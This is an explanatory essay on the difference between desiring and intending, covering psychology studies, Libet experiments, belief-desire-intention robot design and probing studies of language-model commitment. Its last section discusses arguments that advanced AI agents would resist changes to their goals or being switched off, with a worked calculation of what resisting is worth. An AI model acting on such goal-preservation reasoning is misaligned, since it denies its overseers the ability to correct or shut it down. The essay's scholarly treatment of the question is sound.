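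Intentions are hard to measure separately from desires, though. Prestwich et al. (2015) describe an intention as the end of deliberation, which sounds like Mele's account. But they say psychologists typically measure intentions by asking people how far they agree with statements such as "I intend to do X". Someone who badly wants to exercise more but hasn't settled on doing so might still agree quite strongly.

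However people interpret the question, their answers are a fairly good guide to what they do. Across 422 studies, the average correlation between stated intentions and later behaviour was 0.53. But the same desires could produce both the answers and the behaviour. Experiments that changed people's intentions are more informative, and their results are weaker. Interventions that strengthened intentions by an average of 0.66 standard deviations changed behaviour by only 0.33. Most of the gap between intention and behaviour comes from people who strongly intend to do something and then don't.

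Gollwitzer proposed narrowing this gap by having people form *implementation intentions*, which are plans of the form "if situation X arises, I will do Y". A student who wants to revise more might plan to open her textbook as soon as she has cleared away dinner. Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) contrast these plans with goal intentions, which specify only what the person wants to achieve. They cite a 2006 meta-analysis of 94 studies, with over 8,000 participants, in which forming implementation intentions had an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations. A more recent meta-analysis of 642 tests found effects of between 0.27 and 0.66 on people's thoughts, feelings and behaviour. The effects were larger when people put the plan in if-then form, rehearsed it, and were highly motivated to reach the goal.

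In a typical study, everyone has the goal but only some people make a plan, so the plan seems to add something beyond wanting the goal. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that only the strength of people's desires matters, but not for Sinhababu, who thinks that intending also takes a belief about what to do in some situation and a readiness to act on that belief. An if-then plan supplies both. The student may have wanted to revise just as much before she made the plan, but clearing away dinner didn't yet move her to open the book.

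Gollwitzer and Oettingen similarly argue that the plan works by creating a strong link between a cue and a response, so that the situation triggers the action. The benefit of rehearsal fits this explanation. Repeating a plan doesn't usually teach people anything new about the means to their goal, but it could strengthen the link or make the relevant belief come to mind sooner. Planning theorists can also accept this explanation. But studies of whether people remember to act and get started don't directly test the planning theorists' claim that intentions resist reconsideration. A direct test would need students who make the plan and then come to find a film slightly more attractive than revising.

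The plans also needn't result from deciding. Seebaß and colleagues note that people can use planning techniques when a teacher or experimenter tells them to. Someone who repeats a plan an experimenter wrote for her may become settled on it without ever having had an open question about what to do. So the effect is evidence about what being settled on something adds to wanting it, but it doesn't show that becoming settled by deciding makes a difference.

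Seebaß and colleagues also describe John Bargh's research on goals that arise without any plan or decision. A woman goes to a party where she knows nobody and will never see the guests again. The music and clothes prompt her to try to get to know people, as she has at other parties, and she resumes trying after interruptions. She can't report having had this goal. If she really does pursue it flexibly and persistently, it looks like a passively acquired intention, though an odder one than Al's intention to unlock his door, which he could easily report. Seebaß and colleagues write that most psychologists accept these findings. But some well-known experiments in which subtle cues were supposed to change people's behaviour have since failed to replicate, so this evidence is weaker than it once seemed.

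### Timing a decision

In the early 1980s, Benjamin Libet introduced the kind of wrist-bending experiment that Mele took part in. Libet's participants watched a clock hand going round, and after each movement they reported where the clock hand had been when they first felt the urge or intention to move. According to *Happiness in action*, they placed this moment about 200 milliseconds before the movement. Libet also recorded the readiness potential, a slow change in the brain's electrical activity that comes before voluntary movements. *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain* reports that it began about 350 milliseconds before the moment when participants said they had felt the intention. Many readers inferred that the brain decides before the person does. Libet thought that the action begins unconsciously but that people can still veto it.

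Mele objects that the early brain activity could be preparation to move, or an urge that may or may not lead to a decision, rather than a decision itself. The decision could come later, around when people say it does. This objection depends on the distinction between wanting and deciding, but Libet's question about an "urge or intention" doesn't separate the two. Some later writers make the distinction even less clear. *Motivation States for Physical Activity and Sedentary Behavior*, for example, treats what Libet's participants reported as awareness of a *want* to move. According to Feltz and colleagues' summary of his later chapter, Mele thinks newer experiments don't rescue two arguments against free will that he considers already refuted.

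Another objection is that people in these experiments have already made the important decision. *The performance of mind* (2026) points out that Libet's participants consciously intended to move before the readiness potential began, because they had agreed to do so. They only learn late exactly when they are going to move. This seems right, and Maya's situation on Saturday morning is similar. If her foot starts to rise a moment before she notices an intention to step onto the bus, her decision on Thursday could still have had an effect. But the objection doesn't settle what happens when a participant picks one moment over another, which Mele also counts as a decision.

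The size of the delay also depends on how researchers measure it. In a method developed by Matsuhashi and Hallett, people hear tones at random moments and cancel their movement if they are already intending to make it. This places the intention much earlier, 1.42 seconds before the movement. *Detecting traces of consciousness in the process of intending to act* compared this method with Libet's and found that the intention measured with tones begins at about the same time as the readiness potential. The tones may detect an intention that people wouldn't yet have noticed on their own, in which case there may be no single moment when a person first intends to move.

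### Decisions that matter

Libet's participants had no reason to move at one moment rather than another. In *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019) tested whether his results hold for decisions people make for reasons. They showed 18 people pairs of charities. In some blocks, participants pressed a key to choose which charity they wanted to receive $1,000. In others, each charity would get $500 whichever key they pressed. The screens and movements were the same in both kinds of block.

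Participants took 2.3 seconds on average to choose when their choice mattered and 1 second when it didn't. Their choices agreed with their earlier ratings of the charities 91% of the time when the choice mattered and 52% of the time, about chance level, when it didn't. A clear readiness potential appeared before the arbitrary choices, but the signal before the deliberate ones wasn't significantly different from zero.

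The second result is harder to establish, because failing to find a signal doesn't show that there is none. The first statistical analysis was inconclusive about whether the signal was absent from deliberate choices. Another analysis, which measured changes from a baseline just before the movement, gave moderate evidence that it was. Maoz and colleagues also analyzed each participant separately, and found a significant downward trend of the expected kind in 14 of the 18 for arbitrary choices and in 5 for deliberate ones. To check whether slower responses in the deliberate blocks explained the difference, they compared the fastest participants in those blocks with the slowest in the arbitrary blocks, and got much the same result.

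Maoz and colleagues favour a model by Schurger and colleagues in which the readiness potential reflects random drift in brain activity rather than a decision. When people have no reason to move at any particular time, they move when the drift reaches a threshold. Researchers average the activity just before each movement, so they look only at occasions when the drift reached the threshold and are bound to see it building up. Similarly, if we looked only at the minutes before a gambler's winnings reached $100, we would usually see them rising, even if every bet was a fair coin toss. When people have reasons, the value of the options mostly determines what they choose, so this random build-up shouldn't appear.

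If this is right, Libet's results don't show that Maya's brain settled on the bus before she did. Nor does it follow that she settled on it consciously, since deliberate choices could begin unconsciously without producing a readiness potential. Also, Maoz and colleagues looked for a signal that comes just before a key press, but a participant may have chosen a charity a moment earlier and then pressed the key without making any further decision.

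The experiment also doesn't exactly match the distinction between deciding and passively acquiring an intention. Some pairs were easy because the participant had rated one charity much higher than the other, and these choices matched the ratings 99% of the time. By Mele's standard, many participants may not have been unsettled about such pairs, so perhaps they intended to press a key without deciding to. The harder pairs, where choices matched the ratings 83% of the time, are more like case B. But the arbitrary choices may involve decisions too, at least if Mele was right about saying "now!" to himself. Asking participants on each trial whether they had felt unsure what to do would help.

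### Is there one thing in the brain that is the intention?

These experiments are meant to time or strengthen intentions, but Burnston doubts that "intention" picks out a single kind of state. On the usual view, a reasoning system makes a decision and produces an intention, such as "grasp the ice cream", which the motor system then carries out. One problem is that this intention is hard to locate in the brain. *Intention Concepts and Brain-Machine Interfacing* reports that studies have found intention-related activity across the frontal, parietal and even temporal lobes. Another problem is that "grasp the ice cream" doesn't specify a movement. The ice cream might be in a cone or a bowl, and each needs a different grip. A more precise instruction helps a little, but any description in words still fits many different movements.

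Burnston prefers a model in which possible actions compete. When people see an object, their brains begin to prepare actions it allows and to represent the results they expect. If someone sees a bag of almonds and a jug of water, hunger favors eating the almonds and thirst favors drinking the water. The person performs whichever action reaches a threshold first. There is good evidence that the brain prepares several actions at once. When a monkey has two possible targets, neurons in its premotor cortex signal both movements before a cue shows which is correct. When people have to start reaching before they know which target is correct, their hands first move in a direction between the targets.

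Deliberation might work this way too. Burnston suggests that someone thinking about breakfast imagines oatmeal and eggs, and the images compete. If the image of oatmeal wins, he goes to the pantry rather than the fridge. In an experiment by Krajbich and Rangel, people choosing among three foods kept looking back and forth between all of them until just before they chose, but spent more and more of the time on the one they took. If the queue behind you is growing while you hesitate between tea and coffee, the threshold may drop, so that you take whichever you happen to be thinking of.

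Philosophers expect an intention to settle what to do, last until the time comes, guide the movement and feed into further plans, and they expect people normally to be able to say what they intend. In Burnston's model, no single state or stage does all of this. Reaching the threshold settles what to do, but it is an event and doesn't last. The prepared movement can guide the hand, but the brain also prepares movements that lose the competition. A sentence such as "I'll take the bus" is easy to report and to reason with, but Burnston thinks that sentences only bias the competition. He concludes that people refer to different states when they talk about intentions, and that philosophers should say which one they mean. Sofia Bonicalzi similarly argues, in a chapter that Feltz and colleagues summarise, that intentions probably aren't discrete states that cause actions by themselves.

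Planning theorists could reply that they never said one part of the brain had to do everything. Several mechanisms together might keep Maya committed to taking the bus, just as a company can have a policy that no single employee carries out. Burnston would answer that this doesn't explain how she came to act. That is true, but it may still be useful to know whether she took the bus because she had decided to on Thursday or because an advertisement caught her eye at the corner. We can expect her to act differently in future depending on which it was.

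The competition model also doesn't clearly favour either side in the dispute about whether intentions reduce to desires and beliefs. In the model, options compete, and their strength depends on what people want, which looks a lot like Sinhababu's account. But Burnston cites work by Bronfman and colleagues showing that once people reach a decision threshold, they become less sensitive to new information. This is more like the inertia that Bratman described, and the product rule doesn't predict it. The finding concerns short laboratory tasks, though, whereas Maya's decision to take the bus has to last from Thursday night until Saturday morning, while she sleeps, works and thinks about other things.

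## How have builders of artificial agents used the distinction?

Anyone programming a robot to carry out plans has to settle questions that philosophers can leave open, such as where to store a plan and what should make the robot reconsider it. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988), Bratman, Israel and Pollack turned the planning theory into an outline for such a program. They observed that AI researchers had written programs to search for a sequence of actions leading to a given goal, while decision theorists had taken the options as given and asked how to weigh them. A robot needs to do both while the world changes, and if it thinks for too long, the facts it started from may no longer hold.

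### From options to intentions

The program has separate stores for beliefs, desires and intentions. It also has a library of recipes, which are things the robot knows how to do but hasn't necessarily adopted as plans. It reasons in four steps:

1. A means-end reasoner takes an unfinished plan and proposes ways of completing it. If the robot plans to read a certain book today, the proposals might be going to the library and going to the bookshop. Another component, the opportunity analyser, proposes options when something in the surroundings changes, whether or not they serve an existing plan.
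2. A filter removes options that conflict with existing plans.
3. An override mechanism runs alongside the filter and checks options against a set of conditions. If a conflicting option meets one of them, the robot considers it anyway, and the intention it conflicts with is open again.
4. Deliberation weighs the remaining options and produces new intentions, which join the existing plans.

Plans can leave details open, which affects what options the filter removes. A plan to spend all one's cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to buy a book with cash, but not with a plan just to buy the book, because one could pay by credit card. A robot that fills in the details too early will therefore rule out more options than it needs to.

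The filter only saves time if it is much quicker than deliberation. Bratman and colleagues suggest that it could check only whether two actions overlap in time and place. They accept that a quick filter will make mistakes. A "leaky" filter lets through some options that conflict with the robot's plans, and a "clogged" one blocks some that are compatible with them.

In case B, a program like this would propose the bus and the train and then choose between them. Once it had chosen the bus, the filter would keep the train out of further deliberation unless something triggered the override. Case C, in which Maya intends to catch the bus without having decided to, is harder to place because every new intention in this design comes out of the deliberation step, even when only one option reaches it. The program doesn't distinguish between forming an intention by deciding and acquiring one passively.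 A builder may not need it to, since both kinds of intention would function the same way afterwards.

### Writing commitment into the program

This design, later named IRMA, belongs to a family of belief-desire-intention systems. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff, who developed much of the formal theory of these systems in the 1990s, treated the degree of commitment as the designer's choice. In their terms, a *blindly* committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has carried it out. A *single-minded* agent also drops the intention if it comes to believe it can't carry it out. An *open-minded* agent keeps the intention only while it still has the goal.

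Suppose Maya's sister cancels the visit, so catching the bus no longer serves any of Maya's goals. If Maya were blindly committed or single-minded, she would still turn up at the stop on Saturday, because the bus is running and she hasn't caught it yet. If she were open-minded, she would stay at home. A single badly chosen rule can make a program keep an intention that no longer serves any goal, though this would be unusual in a person.

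The alternative is an agent that stores no intentions. At every step, it works out which available action has the highest expected value and does that. Bratman and colleagues accept that this might suit an agent with unlimited computing power. But real agents need time to calculate, and more complicated calculations take longer. Like Maya on Sinhababu's account, such an agent could also switch back and forth between two nearly tied options.

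Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* (2024), argues that builders can largely ignore the dispute about whether intentions reduce to desires and beliefs, because there can be good reasons to give intentions a special role in a program even if they do. This seems right, and it limits what philosophers can learn from these programs. A robot with a separate store of intentions is no evidence against Sinhababu, whose claim is only about people.

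### Rosie's repairs

Bratman and colleagues illustrate the override with Rosie, an imaginary robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie plans to fix a faulty display by replacing its picture tube, and brings a new tube. They call the robot cautious when it reconsiders a plan because of a conflicting option, and bold when it keeps to the plan despite one. The table gives their six scenarios.

| What Rosie finds | Does it reconsider? | Would reconsidering change the plan? | Is reconsidering worth the time? |
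|---|---|---|---|
| The contrast is just turned down | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The old tube is repairable, and repair is slightly better | Yes | Yes | No |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Yes | No | No |
| There is a spare tube, worse than the one Rosie brought | No | No | No |
| The spare is slightly better and easy to compare | No | Yes | Yes |
| The spare is slightly better, but comparing would hold up important work | No | Yes | No |

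Rosie wastes time in the second and third scenarios and misses an opportunity in the fifth. In the sixth, it uses the worse of two tubes, though it would have chosen the better one if it had deliberated. Bratman and colleagues don't count this against the design, because deliberating and then switching would have been worse overall than carrying on.

No override could avoid all these mistakes. If it sent options to deliberation only when the robot would rightly adopt them, the robot could adopt them without deliberating. Designers can only trade one kind of mistake for another, as a small calculation shows.

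Suppose Rosie makes 100 repairs, and each has an alternative that takes 3 minutes to think through. The alternative would save 10 minutes in 20 of the repairs and nothing in the other 80. If Rosie always reconsiders, it spends 300 minutes to save 200, which leaves it 100 minutes worse off than never reconsidering. Now suppose Rosie can see at a glance a feature that only 25 of the repairs have, including 15 of the 20 where the alternative would save time. Reconsidering only those 25 takes 75 minutes and saves 150, for a net gain of 75.

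This policy still wastes half an hour on ten pointless deliberations and misses five chances to save time, but it is much better than always reconsidering or never reconsidering. The gain depends on the glance taking almost no time. If checking for the feature took 45 seconds, checking on all 100 repairs would use up the whole 75 minutes.

### Tileworld

Researchers tested such policies in a simulated world called Tileworld, which Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette introduced in 1990. As Cariani describes it, an agent moves around a grid with obstacles and scores points by pushing tiles into holes. Some holes are worth more points than others, and new ones appear as the agent works. The grid represented an office in which a robot delivers messages.

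In one version, the agent deliberates by calculating a "likely value" for each hole:

likely value = points ÷ (distance to the hole + 2 × total distance from the hole to the tiles needed)

The override is simpler. It reopens deliberation when a new hole is worth more than the current one by some fixed number of points, whatever the distances. Suppose the agent is heading for a 6-point hole 4 steps away, with the tile it needs 1 step from the hole. The likely value is 6 ÷ (4 + 2) = 1. An 8-point hole then appears 10 steps away, with a tile 3 steps from it. If the threshold is one point, the agent reconsiders, but the new hole's likely value is only 8 ÷ (10 + 6) = 0.5, so it carries on. If the new hole had been worth 5 points and been 1 step away, with a tile 1 step from it, its likely value would have been 5 ÷ (1 + 2), or about 1.7. The agent should then have switched, but the override wouldn't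 have reopened deliberation, because the new hole was worth fewer points than the current one.

With a formula this short, the agent could recalculate everything at each step. Pollack and Ringuette said that a separate filter may be redundant when deliberation is extremely simple. Cariani thinks deliberation is harder in many tasks. For example, a program that holds conversations has to judge when to change the subject, and it can't work out the value of every subject it might raise.

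David Kinny and Michael Georgeff (1991) used a variant of Tileworld to compare agents that reconsider at different intervals. Cautious agents deliberated at every clock tick, bold agents only after finishing what they were doing, and others after a fixed number of ticks. The bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they wasted no time on deliberation, but the cautious agents did best when it changed very fast.

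These results support Bratman's claim that stable plans help agents with limited time to think, but they also show that the benefit depends on the surroundings. Maya would do well to be bold, because bus timetables rarely change between Thursday and Saturday, while a courier in a city where roads keep closing should check the route more often. The experiments are weaker evidence about how people plan, because the agents reconsidered at set intervals, and people usually reconsider when something has happened.

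### A rule for when to think again

Cariani makes much the same complaint about timed policies. Whether an agent should reconsider depends on how it and its surroundings have changed, not just on how much time has passed. He also objects that Pollack and Ringuette's rule is too closely tied to one game. Suppose an agent wants to reach 100 points as soon as possible. It has 98 and is walking toward a distant 10-point hole when a 2-point hole appears nearby. It should switch, but an agent following a rule that compares points will ignore the smaller hole.

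The obvious fix, reconsidering if the new option is more desirable overall by a large enough margin, would save little thinking. The agent would have to compare the overall desirability of the two options, which is what deliberation is for.

Martijn Schut and colleagues treated the choice of whether to reconsider as reasoning about reasoning. In one of their models, the agent divides its average distance from all the squares on the board by the number of new holes it thinks have appeared. If the result is larger than its distance from the hole it is heading for, it carries on. Otherwise, it reconsiders. Suppose the agent is 4 steps from its hole and 6 steps from the average square. If it thinks one new hole has appeared, the result is 6 and it carries on. If it thinks three have appeared, the result is 2 and it reconsiders.

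Cariani doubts that these two numbers are good estimates of what they stand for. For instance, the value and distance of the new holes matter too. He also sees little point in calling the comparison "reasoning about reasoning", since the agent is just running a quick test on its surroundings.

His own proposal keeps the quick test and makes it more general. The desirability of an option depends on various factors, which he calls determinants. An agent can know some of these at almost no cost. It should reconsider if a rival option is much better than the current one on *at least one* of these cheap factors:

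value of the rival on that factor − value of the current option on it > threshold for that factor

Each factor has its own threshold. In Tileworld, the factors could include points and distance, so Pollack and Ringuette's rule is a special case. Cariani also limits the comparison to options that answer the same question. If Maya has decided how to get to her sister's, finding a cheaper train can lead her to reconsider, but finding a cheap pair of shoes can't.

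The rule would often work well for Maya. She can see the fares and arrival times at a glance, but she would have to research how crowded the train gets. If the railway halves its fares, she should reconsider. If the train has only become less crowded, she will probably never find out, and Cariani accepts this in exchange for stability.

The rule has two weaknesses that Cariani doesn't discuss. If an agent tracks many factors, almost every rival will be much better on one of them, and the agent will keep deliberating about options that are clearly worse overall. For example, it might keep considering a night coach that is very cheap but arrives at four in the morning. The agent may also overlook a rival that is slightly better in every respect, because no single improvement passes its threshold, even though together they add up to a large one. Higher thresholds reduce the first problem but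 make the second worse. Only simulations can show how much this matters, and Cariani says that his rule still needs testing against the others.

He also suggests that an agent could use a rough model of its own preferences only to judge when to reconsider, and its full preferences to deliberate. If that turns out to be the best design for a planning machine, he thinks it very likely belongs in our models of people too.

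### What could count as intending in a trained system?

Programmers build the store of intentions in a belief-desire-intention system, so they know where the intentions are. A neural network acquires its behaviour through training, and nobody writes such a store into it. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) say that the older frameworks usually treat intention as a basic notion and don't combine easily with statistical learning. They define intention in a way that researchers can apply to a trained system without finding any particular state inside it.

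The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between an intention for the future, the intention *with which* someone acts, and acting intentionally. Ward and colleagues define only the intention with which an agent acts. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome by its action if it would find another action at least as good once that other action was guaranteed to cause the same outcome.

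In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If the garage is worth 20 to him and the insurance pays 50, he gains 30 by burning it down and nothing by leaving it alone. If he would get the payment anyway, he would gain 50 by leaving the garage alone, so he intends to get the money. If the car would be destroyed anyway, he would still gain nothing by leaving the garage alone, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

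An agent may also have several reasons for an action that are sufficient only together. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to get a tax deduction, and wouldn't give for any one of these alone. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if all guaranteed, would make another action just as good. That set includes Alice's three reasons but not the charity's newsletter, which she will also receive.

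The definition covers means as well as ends. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans and operate the machine, because it could skip either step if that step's result were guaranteed. If someone might switch the robot off before it has finished, it also intends to prevent that. These intentions are the robot's counterpart to instrumental desires.

Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, which doesn't require knowing what the system believes or values. Researchers fix an outcome in advance and see whether the system changes what it does. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree if the system always acts optimally, however its surroundings change, and changes its action only when it gains by doing so.

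They apply this test to agents that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. One agent was trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When researchers put the coin directly in front of this agent, it still ran to the end, so by this test it hadn't intended to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped running to the end when the coin was put in front of it, so by the same test it had intended to get the coin. Strictly, the first result shows only that getting the coin wasn't a sufficient reason by itself for the first agent's behaviour.

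The test is harder to apply to language models because they are very sensitive to wording. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make the explosive, it refused. Because its behaviour changed when the user would have the knowledge either way, a naive reading of the test implies that it had intended to teach the user. The model may instead have failed to recognise what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or the new wording may have changed which of its goals had priority.

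The behavioural test is also very permissive, as Ward and colleagues acknowledge. A thermostat that turns off the heating when the room is already warm seems to pass. And the test doesn't separate deciding from wanting a means. In cases A, B and C alike, Maya would stay at home if her sister were certain to visit her instead, so by this definition she takes the bus with the intention of seeing her sister.

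Ward and colleagues say their definition allows for commitment because it concerns choosing a whole policy, which covers the agent's future actions too. But a policy can include switching to the train whenever a poster makes it look attractive. An agent that followed this policy perfectly would be committed only in the sense that it would do whatever the policy specifies.

### Do language models settle on an answer before they reason?

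Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers can therefore look for something like deciding in these models by checking whether the answer is already fixed while the model is still writing out considerations on both sides.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS. They trained probes, small programs that try to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity. They also cut the reasoning short and made the model answer immediately. Separately, they asked another model whether the text so far had indicated an answer. On a test that mostly requires recalling facts, the probes could predict the final answer from near the beginning of the reasoning, long before the text indicated it. On much harder science questions, the probes' accuracy started close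 to chance and improved gradually as the models reasoned.

The models also changed course less often when an answer was already fixed. In DeepSeek-R1's responses to the easier questions, Boppana and colleagues found that the text backtracked, reconsidered or reported a sudden realization in about 2% of steps when the probe was highly confident from start to finish, and in 4.5% otherwise. In one response, the probe first predicted an answer that is correct for an old version of the Python programming language. The model then wrote that the question was about a newer version, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same point.

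These experiments are about reaching a conclusion, whereas *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to deciding what to do. It studied whether two small models would call a tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. A simple probe could predict this choice very well before the model had written any reasoning. The probe's predictions became less accurate early in the reasoning and then recovered, and the earliest predictions agreed with the final ones over 80% of the time.

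Esakkiraja and colleagues then shifted the models' internal activity in the direction common to the tool-calling cases, or in the opposite direction. At the strongest settings, this reversed between 11% and 79% of choices, depending on the model, the test and the direction. An unrelated change of similar size reversed none. The models often rationalized the new choice in their reasoning. For example, one model was asked to play a song when its only tool controlled the volume. It originally explained that it couldn't, but after the shift, its reasoning led to setting the volume to 100.

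It doesn't follow that the models had decided before they started reasoning. As Mele objected to Libet, the early activity could be a leaning that the model usually follows rather than a decision. Someone who knew that Maya dislikes trains could predict her choice before she had made it. The alterations show that the leaning affects the outcome. But because the researchers kept applying them while the model was reasoning, the alterations don't show that the state before the reasoning was enough to settle the choice.

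Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tracked how a model's choices changed as it reasoned. The model, a smaller version of GPT-OSS, had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a grid. At many points in its reasoning, they made it choose a direction immediately. Its preferred direction changed six times per decision on average before settling. In the median case, it settled about halfway through the reasoning. Where the text also stated a choice, the preference had almost always settled earlier, typically by more than 500 tokens (words or pieces of words).

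Okcu and colleagues call this last change the point of "commitment", but warn that the word only describes what they measured. Even a random series of preferences would have a last change. There is some evidence that the preference did settle, though, because the chance that the preferred direction would differ at the next check fell from 13.3% in the first tenth of the reasoning to 1.9% in the last.

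When the model's preferences changed, its reports about its situation seldom did. Okcu and colleagues examined 682 changes of preference, and at least one of six reports about the grid switched between correct and incorrect in only 14 of them. In three failures they describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway. Desires and beliefs could still explain these results, because the model may have weighed the same facts differently, and its reports may not match the information that guides its choices.

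The written reasoning had a large effect on these choices. When Okcu and colleagues gave the model reasoning from a different decision, it tended to choose the direction that reasoning had led to. They also inserted a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. This always reversed the choice when the model gave less than 70% probability to the direction it would eventually have taken, and did so 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 95%.

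Any theory would predict that a stronger preference is harder to overturn, so this result doesn't favor Bratman's view, though it looks a little like resistance to reconsideration. His view would gain support if a model that had settled on a direction resisted changing course more than one that preferred the same direction equally strongly but hadn't settled. The grid experiment also can't show whether the model sticks to a plan from one move to the next. For each move, the model received the current state of the grid with no record of its earlier moves or reasoning, so it had to work out what to do afresh each time, like the agent with no store of intentions.

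*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) likewise defines commitment as the point where a model's preference between possible answers becomes stable, whether or not the preferred answer is right. None of these measures includes feeling unsure what to do, which Mele and Coffman think comes before every decision.

### Planning for a word

Intentions also lead people to look for means, and researchers have found something similar on a very small scale in language models. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count a model as planning without writing the plan down only if a representation of a future word causes the model both to produce that word and to choose earlier words that fit it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses a similar two-part definition. Being able to predict a later word from a model's internal activity isn't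 enough to show planning, since a program that always counts in twos is perfectly predictable but doesn't plan.

Suppose a language model has to complete a sentence about someone who handles financial records. To write "an accountant" rather than "a accountant", it has to choose the article based on the noun that will follow. In models from the Qwen-3 family, Hanna and Ameisen found internal features that represented "accountant" and raised the probability of "an". When they switched these features off, the models got "an" right less often. When they amplified the features in cases where a model had failed, it did much better. Only the model with 14 billion parameters, the largest whose internal features they studied, succeeded consistently.

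The same models rarely planned further ahead. When they wrote rhyming couplets, features for the rhyming sound influenced the last word, but the models didn't choose the earlier words in the line to lead up to it. Jack Lindsey and colleagues (2025) had earlier found more planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, where a feature for "rabbit" controlled the rhyme and also shaped the line leading up to it.

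Choosing "an" so that "accountant" can follow resembles taking a means to an end, and the second condition is a weaker version of Bratman's claim that intending an end gives an agent the problem of finding means to it. But a model could meet both conditions and still drop the planned word as soon as another became slightly more probable. Researchers could test whether the model is settled on the word by raising the probability of another word partway through the line.

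## Does having an end give agent reason to keep it?

A language model that drops a planned word as soon as another becomes more probable does nothing to protect its plan. Some researchers expect more capable systems to protect their aims, because they think keeping an aim is a means of achieving it. Their argument doesn't depend on anything like a decision.

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro described tendencies that he expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design, unless something explicitly counteracts them. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of his talk about the paper, he imagines a malicious arsonist giving a book-loving agent the goal of burning books. The agent would then work against what it had originally wanted. An agent that could foresee this would try to stop anyone from changing its goals.

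In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that agents have a reason to prevent changes to their present final goals, because they are more likely to achieve those goals if they still have them later. He calls this goal-content integrity.

Wanting to keep an end is case A applied to the agent's own mind. The agent wants some end E, believes that continuing to aim at E makes E more likely, and so wants to continue. Its desire to keep the aim is instrumental, like Maya's desire to catch the bus. Bostrom limits the argument to final goals, because a sensible agent will often change its subgoals when it learns something new.

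### What the agent stands to lose

Suppose an agent aims to produce E. It expects to produce 100 units of E if it keeps that aim, and 20 if someone replaces it with the aim of producing F. The agent judges both futures by its current aim, so it counts the replacement as a loss of 80 units of E. Even if it would go on to produce 500 units of F, that wouldn't offset the loss, because it doesn't want F yet.

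These figures limit how strong the desire to keep the aim is. If there is a one in ten chance that someone will replace the aim, a precaution that is certain to work is worth 8 units of E, so the agent shouldn't spend 10 on it. The agent should also accept the replacement if someone offers it 100 extra units of E in return, since the total would then be 120 units instead of 100.

Omohundro and Bostrom both describe cases in which an agent would change its own goals. It might add a desire for revenge and reveal this to its rivals to deter them from harming it. It might also adopt keeping its promises as a final goal because other agents refuse to deal with it until it does. In these cases, changing its aim serves the aim it has now, so the reasoning that usually favours keeping an aim favours changing it. Bostrom also mentions people who decide to have a child and expect to come to value the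 child for its own sake, even if they don't much like children now. They may already want to become people who care in that way.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, used decision theory to study how widely the argument applies, and found that agents with randomly selected desires are biased toward choices that preserve those desires. But an action that serves one of an agent's goals may not serve all of them together, as *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out about a similar argument for self-preservation. Suppose the agent above also wants its owners to be able to correct it, and values this as much as 90 units of E. Letting them replace its aim is then worth 110 units to it, while keeping the aim is worth 100.

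In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that Bostrom also needs an account of what it is to *promote* a goal, and that neither of the main accounts supports his conclusion. On one of them, promoting a goal roughly means making it more probable. The calculation above relies on a similar idea, since it compares expected amounts of E.

### The timing objection

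In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that rationality does not require agents to preserve their goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Omohundro and Bostrom rely only on means-rationality. But an agent that drops an end no longer has it, so it isn't failing to take suitable means to any of its ends.

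In the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a critic simplified one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button today. She paints all day without pressing the button, and the next day, having lost the goal, she does something else. She works toward the goal for as long as she has it, so it seems that she is never irrational.

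The critic replied that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because at that moment she still has the goal and knows she must press the button to achieve it. Southan and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They accept that people are normally irrational if they make sure they will later lack the means to their goals. But they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself, because then the person never fails to achieve a goal they still have.

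The critic seems to be right about Marian. Means-end coherence depends on whether she intends the necessary means, not on whether she eventually succeeds. On the first evening she intends to paint the wall and believes she will do so only if she presses the button, but she doesn't intend to press it. It is hard to see why keeping the goal should be an exception, since letting someone take her paint overnight would leave the wall just as unfinished as losing the goal would.

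But the objection works if Marian gives up her goal on the first evening, instead of keeping it and letting it lapse overnight. Means-end coherence allows her to give up the goal instead of taking the means, and if she does, she never has the goal without intending to press the button.

One might still criticise how she spent the two days as a whole. Andreou (2023) discusses Sergio Tenenbaum's view that someone can be irrational over a period of time without being irrational at any moment in it. This view could answer the timing objection, but it mustn't treat every change of aim as a fault. Haase objects that Tenenbaum's theory suggests it is instrumentally irrational to abandon all particular ends. If Marian gave up on the wall because she found a better use for her weekend, she doesn't seem irrational.

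### Which aim does the agent judge by?

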